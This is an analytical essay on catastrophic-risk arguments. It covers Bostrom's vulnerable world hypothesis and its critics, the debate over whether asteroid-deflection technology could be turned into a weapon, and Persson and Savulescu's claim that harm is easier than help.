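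The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) shows in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* how much of the bomb's cost comes from this one obstacle. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, yet the energy in a nuclear explosion is cheap. One kilotonne of explosive power is about 4.2 trillion joules, or 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost roughly $58,000 at a wholesale electricity price of five cents per kilowatt-hour. Nielsen calculates that one large American bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne. Nuclear destruction is therefore not inherently expensive, but there happens to be no easy way to get the fissile material.

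Designing a bomb is not much of a barrier either. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that someone who already had plutonium could make a crude bomb very simply. Nielsen (2025) reports in *ASI existential risk* that Taylor's remarks led at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, perhaps because fissile material was still hard to get.

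Bostrom counted nine nuclear-armed states in 2019 and wrote that no non-state group is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon. He partly credits treaties and other efforts to stop the bomb from spreading. But the treaties had a great advantage, because inspectors can look for enrichment plants and keep track of plutonium. If bombs could be made with glass, inspectors could not keep track of the world's supply of it.

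This record counts against part of what von Neumann said about bans. Governments have restricted fissile material for decades, far longer than the five years he allowed for military secrets, without having to end nuclear power or the teaching of nuclear physics. He was right that useful and harmful technologies are closely related. An enrichment plant can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, which is one reason the restrictions have not always worked. But when a weapon depends on a scarce ingredient, governments can control the ingredient without restricting most of the science.

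The difficulty of making fissile material kept the bomb away from individuals and small groups, but it did not stop governments that had the bomb from misusing it. The United States used its first bombs on cities, and by 1986 the two superpowers had about 70,000 warheads. President John F. Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Others, including the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, have argued that the chance of nuclear war was always very low. Whoever is right, the danger depended on the judgement of people who already had the weapons. These people also outnumbered the nuclear-armed states. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch.

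Nuclear weapons could also become easier to make. Laser isotope separation might let people enrich uranium with less energy and in smaller plants, which would be harder to find. Bostrom thinks scientists should not work on it, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for the added danger.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care. They can't put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

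The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its exact form, it holds that if technology keeps developing, people will "at some point" gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines this condition by three features:

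1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate, especially when vital national interests are at stake.
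3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This is far short of extinction, but 15% is more than twice the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. World output fell by at most 15% in the Great Depression.

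A weapon can pass this threshold by being very easy to use or very destructive. Bostrom imagines a "moderately easy" nuclear weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Most cities would probably survive in such a world. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a germ that killed billions, one successful group would be enough to bring down civilisation, and he thinks this would probably happen within a few years.

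Some invented figures show how a weapon that is easy to make could kill as many people as a more destructive one that is harder to make. With eight billion people alive, the 15% threshold is 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, so suppose there are 8,000 such people and that each one who can get the weapon uses it once, successfully. If everyone can make a weapon that kills 200,000 people, the total is 1.6 billion deaths, above the threshold. If only one person in a thousand can make it, there are about eight attackers and 1.6 million deaths, far below the threshold. Eight attackers would reach 1.6 billion deaths if each attack killed 200 million people.

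Easy mass destruction is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. He describes three others.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Does someone intend the destruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | Yes |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to use a devastating capability | "Safe first strike": the side that launches its nuclear weapons first survives almost unharmed | Usually |
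| 2b | A great many people gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up | "Worse global warming": the climate warms by 15 or 20 °C instead of 3 °C | No |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter | No |

Only the first two rows involve deliberate misuse. The "safe first strike" case again depends on a technical detail, which is how hard missile submarines are to track. During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's missile submarines in a surprise attack, so whoever struck first could expect retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a reason to attack first.

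Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Can anyone test it?

A hypothesis about what will happen "at some point" has no deadline, so no number of years without a disaster can refute it. Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but says it is not testable in the usual sense, because it covers all possible future technologies. Even if a cheap device wiped out humanity, that would not show the disaster had been nearly inevitable. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that statistics cannot settle the matter until people draw a black ball or empty the urn.

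Simple arithmetic supports the critics here. Suppose that people have made 1,000 inventions, that each had the same independent chance of being a black ball, and that none was. By the usual statistical standard, this record rules out a chance above about 0.3% per invention. But if the chance were 0.3%, the next 1,000 inventions would include at least one black ball with a probability of

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

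So a perfect record is just as compatible with an urn that contains no black balls as with almost certain disaster over an equally long future.

This makes the hypothesis a poor basis for prediction, but people can still find it more or less plausible. Nielsen points out that hardly anyone suspected discoveries such as nuclear weapons a few decades before they arrived. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire, and would think it absurd that a spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start that fire. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could live in a vulnerable world without knowing it.

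The economist Robin Hanson noted in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post of November 2018, that many people in the technology industry believed small groups could do increasing damage. He had yet to see anyone produce data showing this trend over time for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose at an accelerating rate up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were only about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

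Hanson's point is a good reply to anyone who says the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom, who worries about a sudden jump, because a graph of the damage one person could do would have looked just as reassuring the day before someone discovered the bomb made of glass.

### Inventions that protect

One invention can make another safer, so the simplest version of the urn is wrong to give each ball a fixed colour. Fire, as Nielsen notes, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant materials. Bostrom accounts for this by describing vulnerabilities as opening when a dangerous technology appears and closing when an affordable defence does. He also recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

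*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that faster progress of every kind, with many inventors working at once, would be safer than caution. It assumes that every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, one of them black and one its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw five at a time, the two come out together 44% of the time, and the black ball comes out first only 28% of the time.

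The arithmetic is right, but the assumption is doubtful. The essay bases it on harmless inventions far outnumbering dangerous ones, which doesn't show that any harmless invention stops a particular weapon. Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear explosions. The essay suggests stronger buildings and cities spread over much larger areas, but rebuilding every city would take decades, and if nuclear weapons were easy to make, an attacker would need only an afternoon. Nielsen also warns that even a simple weapon can be very hard to defend against.

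*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) points out that a society that invents a defence must still deploy it fully and decide to use it in time to stop an attack. Defences would also have to work against every kind of dangerous technology. For this reason, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on them, though it accepts that they might prevent some of the risks.

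The essay makes a better case against governments trying to choose which technologies to slow down. A ban on laser isotope separation, for example, would stop law-abiding companies from using it to make fuel for power stations, but might have little effect on North Korea. The method could then be used mostly by the people the ban was meant to stop. This problem matters less for methods so complex that a weapons programme would have to copy them from openly published research.

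### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom considers several other ways to protect a vulnerable world and finds none of them sufficient. Stopping all technological progress is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Restricting materials works well for some weapons, but not if the ingredients are already widely available, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

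Bostrom estimates that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. He thinks a new weapon that let an ordinary person kill at least a million people might about as easily let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The range from one million people to all eight billion spans about 3.9 factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only if there were fewer than twice as many as needed, and a factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten. Dividing 0.3 by 3.9 gives about 8%, in line with his estimate.

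He concludes that only two changes would give the world a general ability to cope with black balls. One is preventive policing good enough to catch nearly anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, which is the main answer to easy nukes. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, which is the main answer to a safe first strike. Some dangers would require both, because a single state that refused to police its citizens could put everyone else at risk.

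To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a system with the deliberately Orwellian name "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. Software analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

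Bostrom also argues that waiting for a clear threat could be fatal. After decades of effort, the superpowers had made only limited cuts in their nuclear arsenals, although both accepted that the danger was real. A surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a blogger might explain an easy method of mass destruction tomorrow and leave governments only days or hours to respond. Governments might therefore have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby. Bostrom admits that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to use it that way.

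Bostrom's critics think that stronger governance could do more harm than the dangers it is meant to prevent. Hanson objected that Bostrom's paper says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance, and that making policy for extreme cases tends to produce bad policy. Bostrom had explained that the drawbacks were already well known, and he does list several, including the risk that a bad world government might never lose power. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, some of them against their own people. A world government would have good reason to crush dissent and hold back any invention that threatened its power. It would probably want dangerous weapons too, and Bostrom himself suggests that it might keep a nuclear arsenal.

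One reader commented that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* exaggerates Bostrom's position. The reader is right that when Bostrom writes that every state must watch its citizens continuously, he is discussing a particular case, a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single attack. Bostrom also says he is not judging whether surveillance would be desirable overall. But this does not fully answer the essay. Bostrom's argument about timing implies that governments would have to build the system before they knew whether the weapon existed, so they would accept the danger of tyranny for protection they might never need.

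Bostrom says that the case for surveillance and global governance grows with the probability that the hypothesis is true. The critics also count the risk that these measures would lead to tyranny. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a black ball that would devastate the world without surveillance, and that surveillance would prevent half of these disasters. Surveillance would then reduce the risk by five percentage points, but if it also created a 6% risk of an equally terrible tyranny, the world would be worse off. Neither side has reliable estimates of any of these numbers, and they can't be derived from the general argument.

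Only governments have had nuclear weapons so far, which makes the trade-off harder still. Bostrom concedes that better surveillance at home would not obviously help with dangers that come from states, and might make them worse, because the bloodiest wars in history depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their people efficiently.

Nielsen asks whether people could design what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect preparations for a catastrophe while giving very strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. He thinks surveillance could be much better than it has been, since most past systems had little outside oversight and served the regime that ran them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories afterwards. These are still ideas, and neither removes the main worry, which is that a later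 government could change the rules.

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials and equipment and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. Such measures have worked fairly well for fissile material, which is scarce and takes large plants to produce, but they would be useless if a bomb could be made from something as common as glass.

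## Asteroid deflection: can a defence be turned into a weapon?

If an asteroid is heading for the Earth, a small push given early enough will make it miss. But a push could also put a harmless asteroid on course for the Earth. In 1994 the astronomer Carl Sagan and the planetary scientist Steven Ostro argued that this risk made deflection technology more dangerous than the asteroids.

The idea was already about 30 years old. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an assessment for philanthropists, traces it to Dandridge Cole, an American aerospace thinker who set it out with Donald Cox in their 1964 book *Islands in Space*. According to The Space Review's *The dawn of the age of DART*, Cole and Cox proposed "planetoid bombs" that would strike enemy targets and serve as the "ultimate deterrent".

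### Sagan and Ostro's argument

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, estimated that about 2,000 asteroids at least a kilometre wide cross the Earth's orbit. Astronomers had found only about 100 of them. An asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide hitting the Earth would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, ruin agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Such a catastrophe happens about once every 500,000 years.

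The most discussed method was to set off nuclear explosions just above the asteroid's surface. A single push that changed the asteroid's speed by more than about one metre per second would break it apart. Sagan and Ostro therefore thought the only prudent approach was to "herd" it with several smaller explosions, of 20 megatons or less, and measure its path after each one. They also mentioned crashing a fast spacecraft into the asteroid, or fitting it with an engine that would throw rock from the asteroid into space.

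They argued that any such method could also be used to make an asteroid hit the Earth. They conceded that this would be harder than deflecting one, but not by "orders of magnitude". Their best example was asteroid 1991 OA. With two colleagues, they calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons, or three of the largest they had in mind, could turn it towards the Earth in 2070.

Such chances were rare among the asteroids astronomers already knew, because only about one a century passed close enough. But a catalogue of all 2,000 would be 20 times as long, so a suitable asteroid might pass about every five years. An attacker could then choose an asteroid from the same survey that warned people of natural impacts.

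Sagan and Ostro argued that even if only a madman would steer an asteroid towards Earth, madmen sometimes run modern states. In early 1945, for example, Hitler ordered the destruction of what the German people would need to survive. Sagan and Ostro also worried about religious fanatics, people seeking revenge and careless technicians. Other countries might notice a series of nuclear explosions in space, but perhaps nobody would be watching 300 million kilometres away, and the attacker might be able to hide the flashes behind the asteroid.

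### The break-even point

One catastrophe every 500,000 years means odds of about 1 in 5,000 per century, or 1 in 500,000 per year. A defence cannot remove more risk than that. Suppose it stops a fraction *e* of natural catastrophes but adds a yearly chance *m* that someone will cause one deliberately. The total yearly risk is then approximately

(1 − *e*) × 1/500,000 + *m*.

This is higher than the original risk whenever *m* is greater than *e*/500,000. So even a perfect defence (*e* = 1) makes people less safe if the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse is above 1 in 500,000. For a defence that stops half of all impacts, the threshold is 1 in a million.

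Sagan and Ostro estimated that a catastrophic impact would kill 1.5 billion people, which averages out at 3,000 deaths a year from natural impacts. A yearly chance of misuse of 1 in 10,000 would be 50 times the natural risk, or an average of 150,000 deaths a year.

They called the yearly probability of misuse "unknown but probably much higher" than that of a natural impact. Sagan had made the same comparison in 1992. Nautilus' *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits* reports that he put the odds of needing a defence in any 50-year period at about 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 500,000 per year.

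The limit is so low that nobody could prove that misuse would stay below it, but Sagan and Ostro did not prove that misuse would exceed it either. Only catastrophes that would not otherwise have happened should count towards *m*. A tyrant who would have started a nuclear war anyway adds nothing to *m* by using an asteroid instead. The calculation also leaves out smaller impacts. Sagan and Ostro expected one as powerful as the largest nuclear bomb about every thousand years, and saving a city from such an impact would also count in favour of a defence.

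### The case for waiting

Sagan and Ostro recommended searching for asteroids first and developing ways to deflect them later. The proposed Spaceguard survey would use six telescopes to find more than 95% of large asteroids within 30 years, for $300 million. Astronomers would probably discover a dangerous asteroid decades or centuries before it arrived. That would leave time to build a defence, probably a cheaper and safer one than anyone could design in 1994.

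This makes the break-even point even lower. If a defence built in advance helped only with the 5% of large asteroids that the survey missed, it would remove a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million. Even that overstates the benefit, because nobody can deflect an asteroid before noticing it.

Comets from the outer solar system are an exception, since there may be only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought comets of all kinds might account for as much as a quarter of the serious danger. But they believed a defence against those with short warning times was more than civilisation could afford and would bring unacceptable new risks.

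In *The dawn of the age of DART*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney says that Sagan and Ostro wanted to delay even the surveys. In their 1994 article, however, they called the Spaceguard survey arguably a reasonable and cost-effective precaution. They did worry that astronomers would report thousands of near misses before finding an asteroid that was going to hit, which would frighten people and might lead them to demand a defence against threats that did not exist.

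### What people did instead

On 26 September 2022, NASA tested a defence against asteroids by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither was a danger to the Earth. Stevenson reports in *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence* that scientists expected the collision alone to change Dimorphos's orbital period by seven minutes. The change was about 33 minutes, because the rock thrown out by the impact gave the asteroid an extra push.

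The European Space Agency (ESA) then sent its Hera spacecraft to inspect the damage, and it reached Dimorphos in November 2026. Greenwood (2026), in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, reports that the impact flattened one face of the asteroid and left a crater across its entire width. Scientists had debated whether Dimorphos would have a crater, a new shape or no change, and Hera's principal investigator, Patrick Michel, said the answer was "all three at once". The asteroid is also tumbling and surrounded by boulders, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026). Hera's tasks include measuring the asteroid's mass and structure, which should help explain why it moved so much further than simulations had predicted. ESA hopes this will turn a single experiment into a reliable method.

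It took a real collision to show how large the extra push could be, which is an argument against waiting. Sagan and Ostro could have replied that decades of warning would leave time for tests. DART was also far from a weapon, since it changed the speed of Dimorphos by less than three millimetres per second and Dimorphos still orbits Didymos.

Astronomers have now tracked most of the large asteroids. Stevenson wrote in 2023 that none of the asteroids detected posed a real risk of hitting the Earth in the next century or so. A defence against large asteroids would therefore remove even less risk than Sagan and Ostro assumed, and the case for building a defence soon now rests mainly on smaller objects. Deudney estimates that there are about 300,000 asteroids the size of the one that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908, nearly all of them undiscovered. A spacecraft built to deflect one of those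 could save a city, but it would be poorly suited to destroying civilisation.

### Hitting is harder than missing

A Founders Pledge publication argues that being able to deflect asteroids does not mean being able to aim them. A defender can push an asteroid anywhere except towards the Earth, while an attacker has to hit the Earth, which is a small target in space.

RAND researchers had already studied the problem in an appendix to *Space Weapons, Earth Wars* (2002). Preston, Johnson and colleagues explain that the distance an asteroid shifts is proportional to the change in its speed and to the time before it arrives. In a rough calculation that ignores the curve of the orbit, a defender has to shift the asteroid by about the radius of the Earth, or 6,400 kilometres. An attacker who starts with an asteroid that would pass halfway between the Earth and the Moon has to shift it by about 192,000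 kilometres.

| Task | Time before arrival | Change in speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| Make an asteroid miss the Earth | 20 years | 1 centimetre per second |
| Make an asteroid hit the Earth | 20 years | 30 centimetres per second |
| Make an asteroid hit the Earth | 3 months | 24 metres per second |

With the same warning time, the attacker needs a push 30 times as strong as the defender's, or 2,400 times as strong if the attack has to happen within three months. Sagan and Ostro's claim that attack is not much harder than defence is therefore plausible only for an attacker who can wait for an unusually convenient asteroid, such as 1991 OA.

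The push also has to be accurate. Preston and colleagues calculated that a 1% error could move the point of impact by about 1,000 kilometres. To be sure of damaging a particular large target, the attacker would have to control the change in speed to one part in 10,000. DART shifted its asteroid almost five times as far as the force of the collision alone would have done. Extra movement like this helps a defender, but it could make an attacker miss the Earth. An attacker could correct the course with further pushes, as in Sagan and Ostro's herding method. Hera's measurements may help attackers as well as defenders, because both need to know how an asteroid responds to a push.

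Aiming would be a serious problem for an army, but a much smaller one for a doomsday cult that could move a large asteroid, because the cult would not need to hit a particular city to destroy civilisation. In the example above, the asteroid would still hit somewhere on Earth if the push were in the right direction but about 3% too strong or too weak, since 6,400 is about 3% of 192,000.

### A slow and expensive weapon

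Preston and colleagues concluded that an asteroid would be a bad weapon even if someone could aim it. One more than a kilometre wide would not be useful as a deterrent, because nobody would believe a threat to cause a mass extinction. But smaller ones could do as much damage as nuclear weapons, and suitable ones would pass often. The Moon's distance from the Earth is about 60 times the Earth's radius, so about 60 × 60 = 3,600 times as many asteroids pass within that distance as hit the Earth. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth once every 300 years, one would pass closer than the Moon about once a month.

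But an attack would take months or longer from decision to impact, and an enemy could use that time to force the attacker to call it off. The equipment would also cost at least ten times as much as developing and producing nuclear weapons, and would be hard to hide except inside a large civilian space programme. Since cheaper and faster weapons of mass destruction exist, the researchers expected this one to remain "safely in the realm of science fiction".

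The Founders Pledge author agrees, and adds that each asteroid can be used only once and might kill the attacker's friends as well as enemies. Even a very fast asteroid, travelling at 240,000 miles per hour, would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to the Earth, and the defenders could use that time to deflect it again. Anyone able to move a large asteroid could probably build simpler weapons, and biological weapons would be a much cheaper means of mass destruction.

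The author admits that the weakest of these points is probably the claim that armies rarely want to cause as much damage as possible. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons of doubtful military value, and cults such as Aum Shinrikyo have wanted to kill nearly everyone. The cost is a better reason to doubt that a cult would choose an asteroid.

Defenders could deflect the asteroid again only if they noticed it in time and had the means ready. Preston and colleagues warn that even an advanced country would have little chance of stopping a large asteroid it noticed late. This is a problem for Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait, because if one country secretly built the technology while all the others waited, nobody would be ready to stop an attack.

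That raises the question of who should control the technology. Sagan and Ostro thought it "wildly unrealistic" to expect that sharing it among many countries, or giving it only to the United Nations, would make it safe. Aerospace Corporation (2018) says the United States could act alone or let an international agency coordinate the response, but that sharing the technology would risk its misuse by another country. In *Planet wars*, Deudney prefers an international agency dedicated to asteroid deflection, and would keep private companies out. Such an agency would make a secret attack by one member harder, though all the members would learn how to move asteroids.

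### If people settle other planets

In his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, Deudney argues that the danger would grow if people settled other parts of the solar system. He accepts that people on Earth have little reason to use asteroids against each other, since the effects on the climate would make a large attack suicidal. Colonists on Mars would not have to live with those effects. They would also be closer to the main asteroid belt and would depend on space technology for almost everything.

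Deudney expects that large-scale mining and construction in space would require people to steer asteroids routinely and very precisely. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, a reply to his book, accepts that a mining industry might one day make it practical to aim asteroids as weapons. But it suggests that miners would probably take their factory to the asteroid and send back only the refined products, in which case they would not learn to steer asteroids accurately. It also argues that any sensible defence programme would track large asteroids and notice if someone moved one. A spy in the tracking organisation might hide the change, so several organisations should track asteroids independently.

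The Founders Pledge author grants that the danger may rise in such a future, but still considers asteroid weapons unlikely. A society able to move asteroids at will would have better weapons, such as energy beams that travel at the speed of light. Colonists might also have allies on Earth, or want its resources intact. These are reasonable guesses about the politics of societies that do not exist. The objection about aiming rests on physics and engineering, but it would weaken if people became good at moving asteroids.

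### Unlikely, but not impossible

None of this shows that an asteroid attack is impossible. The Founders Pledge author estimates only that people are unlikely to develop asteroid weapons. The general argument still holds if it means only that a hostile person could use a powerful enough deflection technology to cause mass destruction.

The difficulty of aiming does refute part of Sagan and Ostro's case, however. They claimed that any method of deflecting an asteroid could also be used to direct one at the Earth. But making an asteroid miss requires much less control than making it hit, so a method could work perfectly as a defence and still be too weak or unpredictable to use as a weapon. The conditional reading of the general argument fails for such a method, because its promoters promise only that the asteroid will miss.

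The other objections only make an attack less likely. Delay, cost and the risk of discovery might deter nearly everyone, but Sagan and Ostro were worried about the rare person they would not deter. Easier weapons make asteroids less of a concern but do not make the world any safer, because people who want to cause mass destruction can try those instead.

### Preparing for weapons nobody can predict

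The Founders Pledge author does not recommend spending money specifically on preventing asteroid attacks. Donors who disagree could promote agreements between countries to share their exact deflection plans, ban highly manoeuvrable deflection systems or keep mined asteroids a safe distance from the Earth. But asteroid weapons are one possibility among many, including some that nobody has thought of. People are bad at predicting which technologies will appear, so a donor who tried to pick the right one would probably be wrong.

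The author therefore prefers measures that would help whatever the next weapon is. Donors could train more specialists in arms control, improve technology forecasting and protect dangerous systems of every kind from hackers. They could also support fair rules for sharing resources in space, so that no single power controls enough energy to build almost any weapon.

Broad measures make good use of the general argument, which gives a reason to expect dangerous technologies without identifying them. But arms control experts still need something definite to look for, as they do in nuclear inspections.

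The author allows for specific measures when a specific danger appears. For instance, if a space agency ever organised a large deflection, donors could pay for better security, because terrorists might hack the mission and threaten to let the asteroid hit. Waiting until then makes sense because such a mission would take a long time to prepare and would be easy to notice. Waiting would be much riskier with a weapon like Bostrom's bomb made of glass, which anyone could build as soon as they learned how.

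## Moral enhancement: the claim that harm is easier than help

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that people can usually harm one another far more easily than they can help. Asteroids are an exception, because it is easier to push one away from the Earth than towards it. But if harm is usually easier, technology makes people more dangerous as it makes them more powerful. Persson and Savulescu think scientists should respond by looking for drugs, genetic changes or other biological treatments that would improve people's moral motives.

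### The argument step by step

The two philosophers first published their case in 2008. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their summary of it before attacking it. Together with their account of how morality evolved, it gives the following argument:

1. People can harm others more easily than they can benefit them to the same extent.
2. Science and technology increase both powers, so they increase the harm that one person or a small group can do.
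3. Human moral motives evolved in small groups with simple tools, and have changed little since.
4. Among billions of people, a few are bound to want to cause harm on a huge scale.
5. The capacity to cause such harm is therefore spreading faster than the restraint that would contain it.

Persson and Savulescu most fear "ultimate harm", which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. This is far worse than mass destruction as most writers use the term, since even a germ that killed half of humanity would not cause it. They believe that around the middle of the twentieth century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world. In this century, they expect perhaps millions of people to gain it through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. In this very broad version of the general argument, they name the technologies but do not explain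 how millions of people would get a world-destroying form of any of them.

Persson and Savulescu's claim about evolution concerns altruism and the sense of justice, which they regard as the core of morality. *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015), an outline of their book, describes people as caring most about the near future and those close to them, and as unable to respond properly to the suffering of large numbers. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell objected that hostility to outsiders is not fixed, because people develop it in response to threats. In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019), Persson and Savulescu accept this, but reply that people who stop being hostile to strangers do not necessarily start to care about them, and may simply find trade profitable. They also accept that morality has progressed, though much less than technology.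 Modern readers can still learn about right and wrong from the Buddha or Socrates, while the physics of that time is out of date.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity should develop "moral bioenhancement", which means improving moral motives by biological means. Education is probably not enough, because people often know what is right but lack the motivation to do it. One of their examples is Ritalin, a drug for attention deficit disorder, which improves self-control and reduces impulsive violence. The hormone oxytocin is less promising on its own, because its good effects tend to reach only a person's own group. They therefore want people to combine any treatment with moral reasoning. They admit that no effective technique is close, and claim only that humanity may need one.

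### Killing and saving

The claim that harming is easier than benefiting can mean at least three things. It can mean that one act can kill more people than one act can save, that there are more ways to break a working system than to improve it, or that destruction is easier than protection for a whole society. The argument about technology depends on the claim about societies, but most of Persson and Savulescu's examples concern single acts and fragile systems.

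Their best-known example is that most of their readers could, on any day, drive into a crowd and kill several people. Few will ever have the chance to save as many, because that many lives would have to be in danger and the rescuer would have to be able to remove the threat. In 2008 they used the example of the previous year's Virginia Tech shootings, in which a gunman killed 32 people within minutes. They thought it was almost never possible to save 32 lives that quickly.

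Harris called this "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a man tried to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit carrying 290 people. A passenger, Jasper Schuringa, jumped on him and probably saved everyone on board, nine times as many people as the gunman killed. Persson and Savulescu replied that such opportunities are exceedingly rare. They are right, since Schuringa could save the passengers only because someone else was trying to kill them.

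Charitable donations are harder for them to explain. They accept that most people in rich countries could each save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most effective aid agencies. But they say this is possible only because the world is so unequal and others have already built the agencies, and that a fair comparison would include equally efficient "harm agencies" that killed people on a donor's behalf. However, what one person can easily do depends partly on what others have chosen to build, and people have built aid agencies but not harm agencies.

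Harris also argued that a nurse could give 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps in about the time the gunman took to kill 32 people, and that handguns took centuries to develop while the vaccine took only years. Persson and Savulescu answered with smallpox, which killed 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every country to eradicate it. They think a deliberate release of a modified virus could kill at least as many people much sooner.

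They are right that an attack can kill people faster than a vaccine can save them, but which has the larger effect depends on how many years one counts. Smallpox killed three hundred million people in a century, an average of three million a year, so eradication has saved roughly that many lives each year since 1977 and will go on doing so.

These examples show that an ordinary person has more chances to kill than to save, but not that one act can always kill more people than any act can save. As Harris notes, a vote to pay for vaccines or famine relief takes a few minutes and can save thousands or even millions of people.

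### Breaking a working system

Persson and Savulescu compare a person's life to a house of cards. Removing one card can bring the house down, but keeping it up requires nearly all the cards to stay in place. A body likewise depends on many things working, and a killer has to stop only one of them. The comparison is convincing, and it also applies to ecosystems and machines. A random change to an engine part is much more likely to damage the engine than to improve it.

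They also argue that killing someone is a greater harm than saving the same person is a benefit, because the killer takes away the victim's whole future, while the rescuer provides only one of the many things the person needs to have a future. This seems inconsistent with their own definition of a benefit, which is an act that leaves someone better off than they would have been without it. A woman who would have drowned without her rescuer gains her whole future, so by that definition rescuing her is as great a benefit as killing her would have been a harm.

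A house of cards is also unusually fragile, because it has no spare parts and cannot repair itself. Suppose that a system has 100 parts, that it needs all of them, and that each has a 1% chance of failing in a year. The chance that the whole system survives the year is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If every part has an independent spare, with the same 1% chance of failing, both fail together only once in 10,000 cases. The chance of surviving the year is then

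0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

Spares, such as a second kidney or a city's second hospital, protect less against an attacker than against accidents, because the attacker can destroy the part and its spare together. But how easily a system breaks depends on how people build it, not just on how many parts it has.

### From one killer to a whole society

The examples of the car and the house of cards do not show that destruction is easier than protection for a society. Opportunities to rescue people from an attack are rare because attacks are rare. Schuringa found that when an attack happens, there is also an opportunity to stop it. The rarity of rescues is therefore not evidence of how often defenders succeed when they are needed.

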